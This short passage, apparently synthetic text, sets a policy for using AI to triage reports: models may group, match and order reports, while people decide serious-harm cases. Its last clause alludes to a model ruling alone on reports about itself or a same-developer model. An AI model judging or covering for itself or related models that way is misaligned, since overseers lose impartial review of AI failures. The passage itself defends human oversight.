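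AI can safely group reports, suggest matches and decide what people read first. People should make the final decision on any report that alleges serious harm, and no model should decide alone on a report about itself or another model from the same developer.
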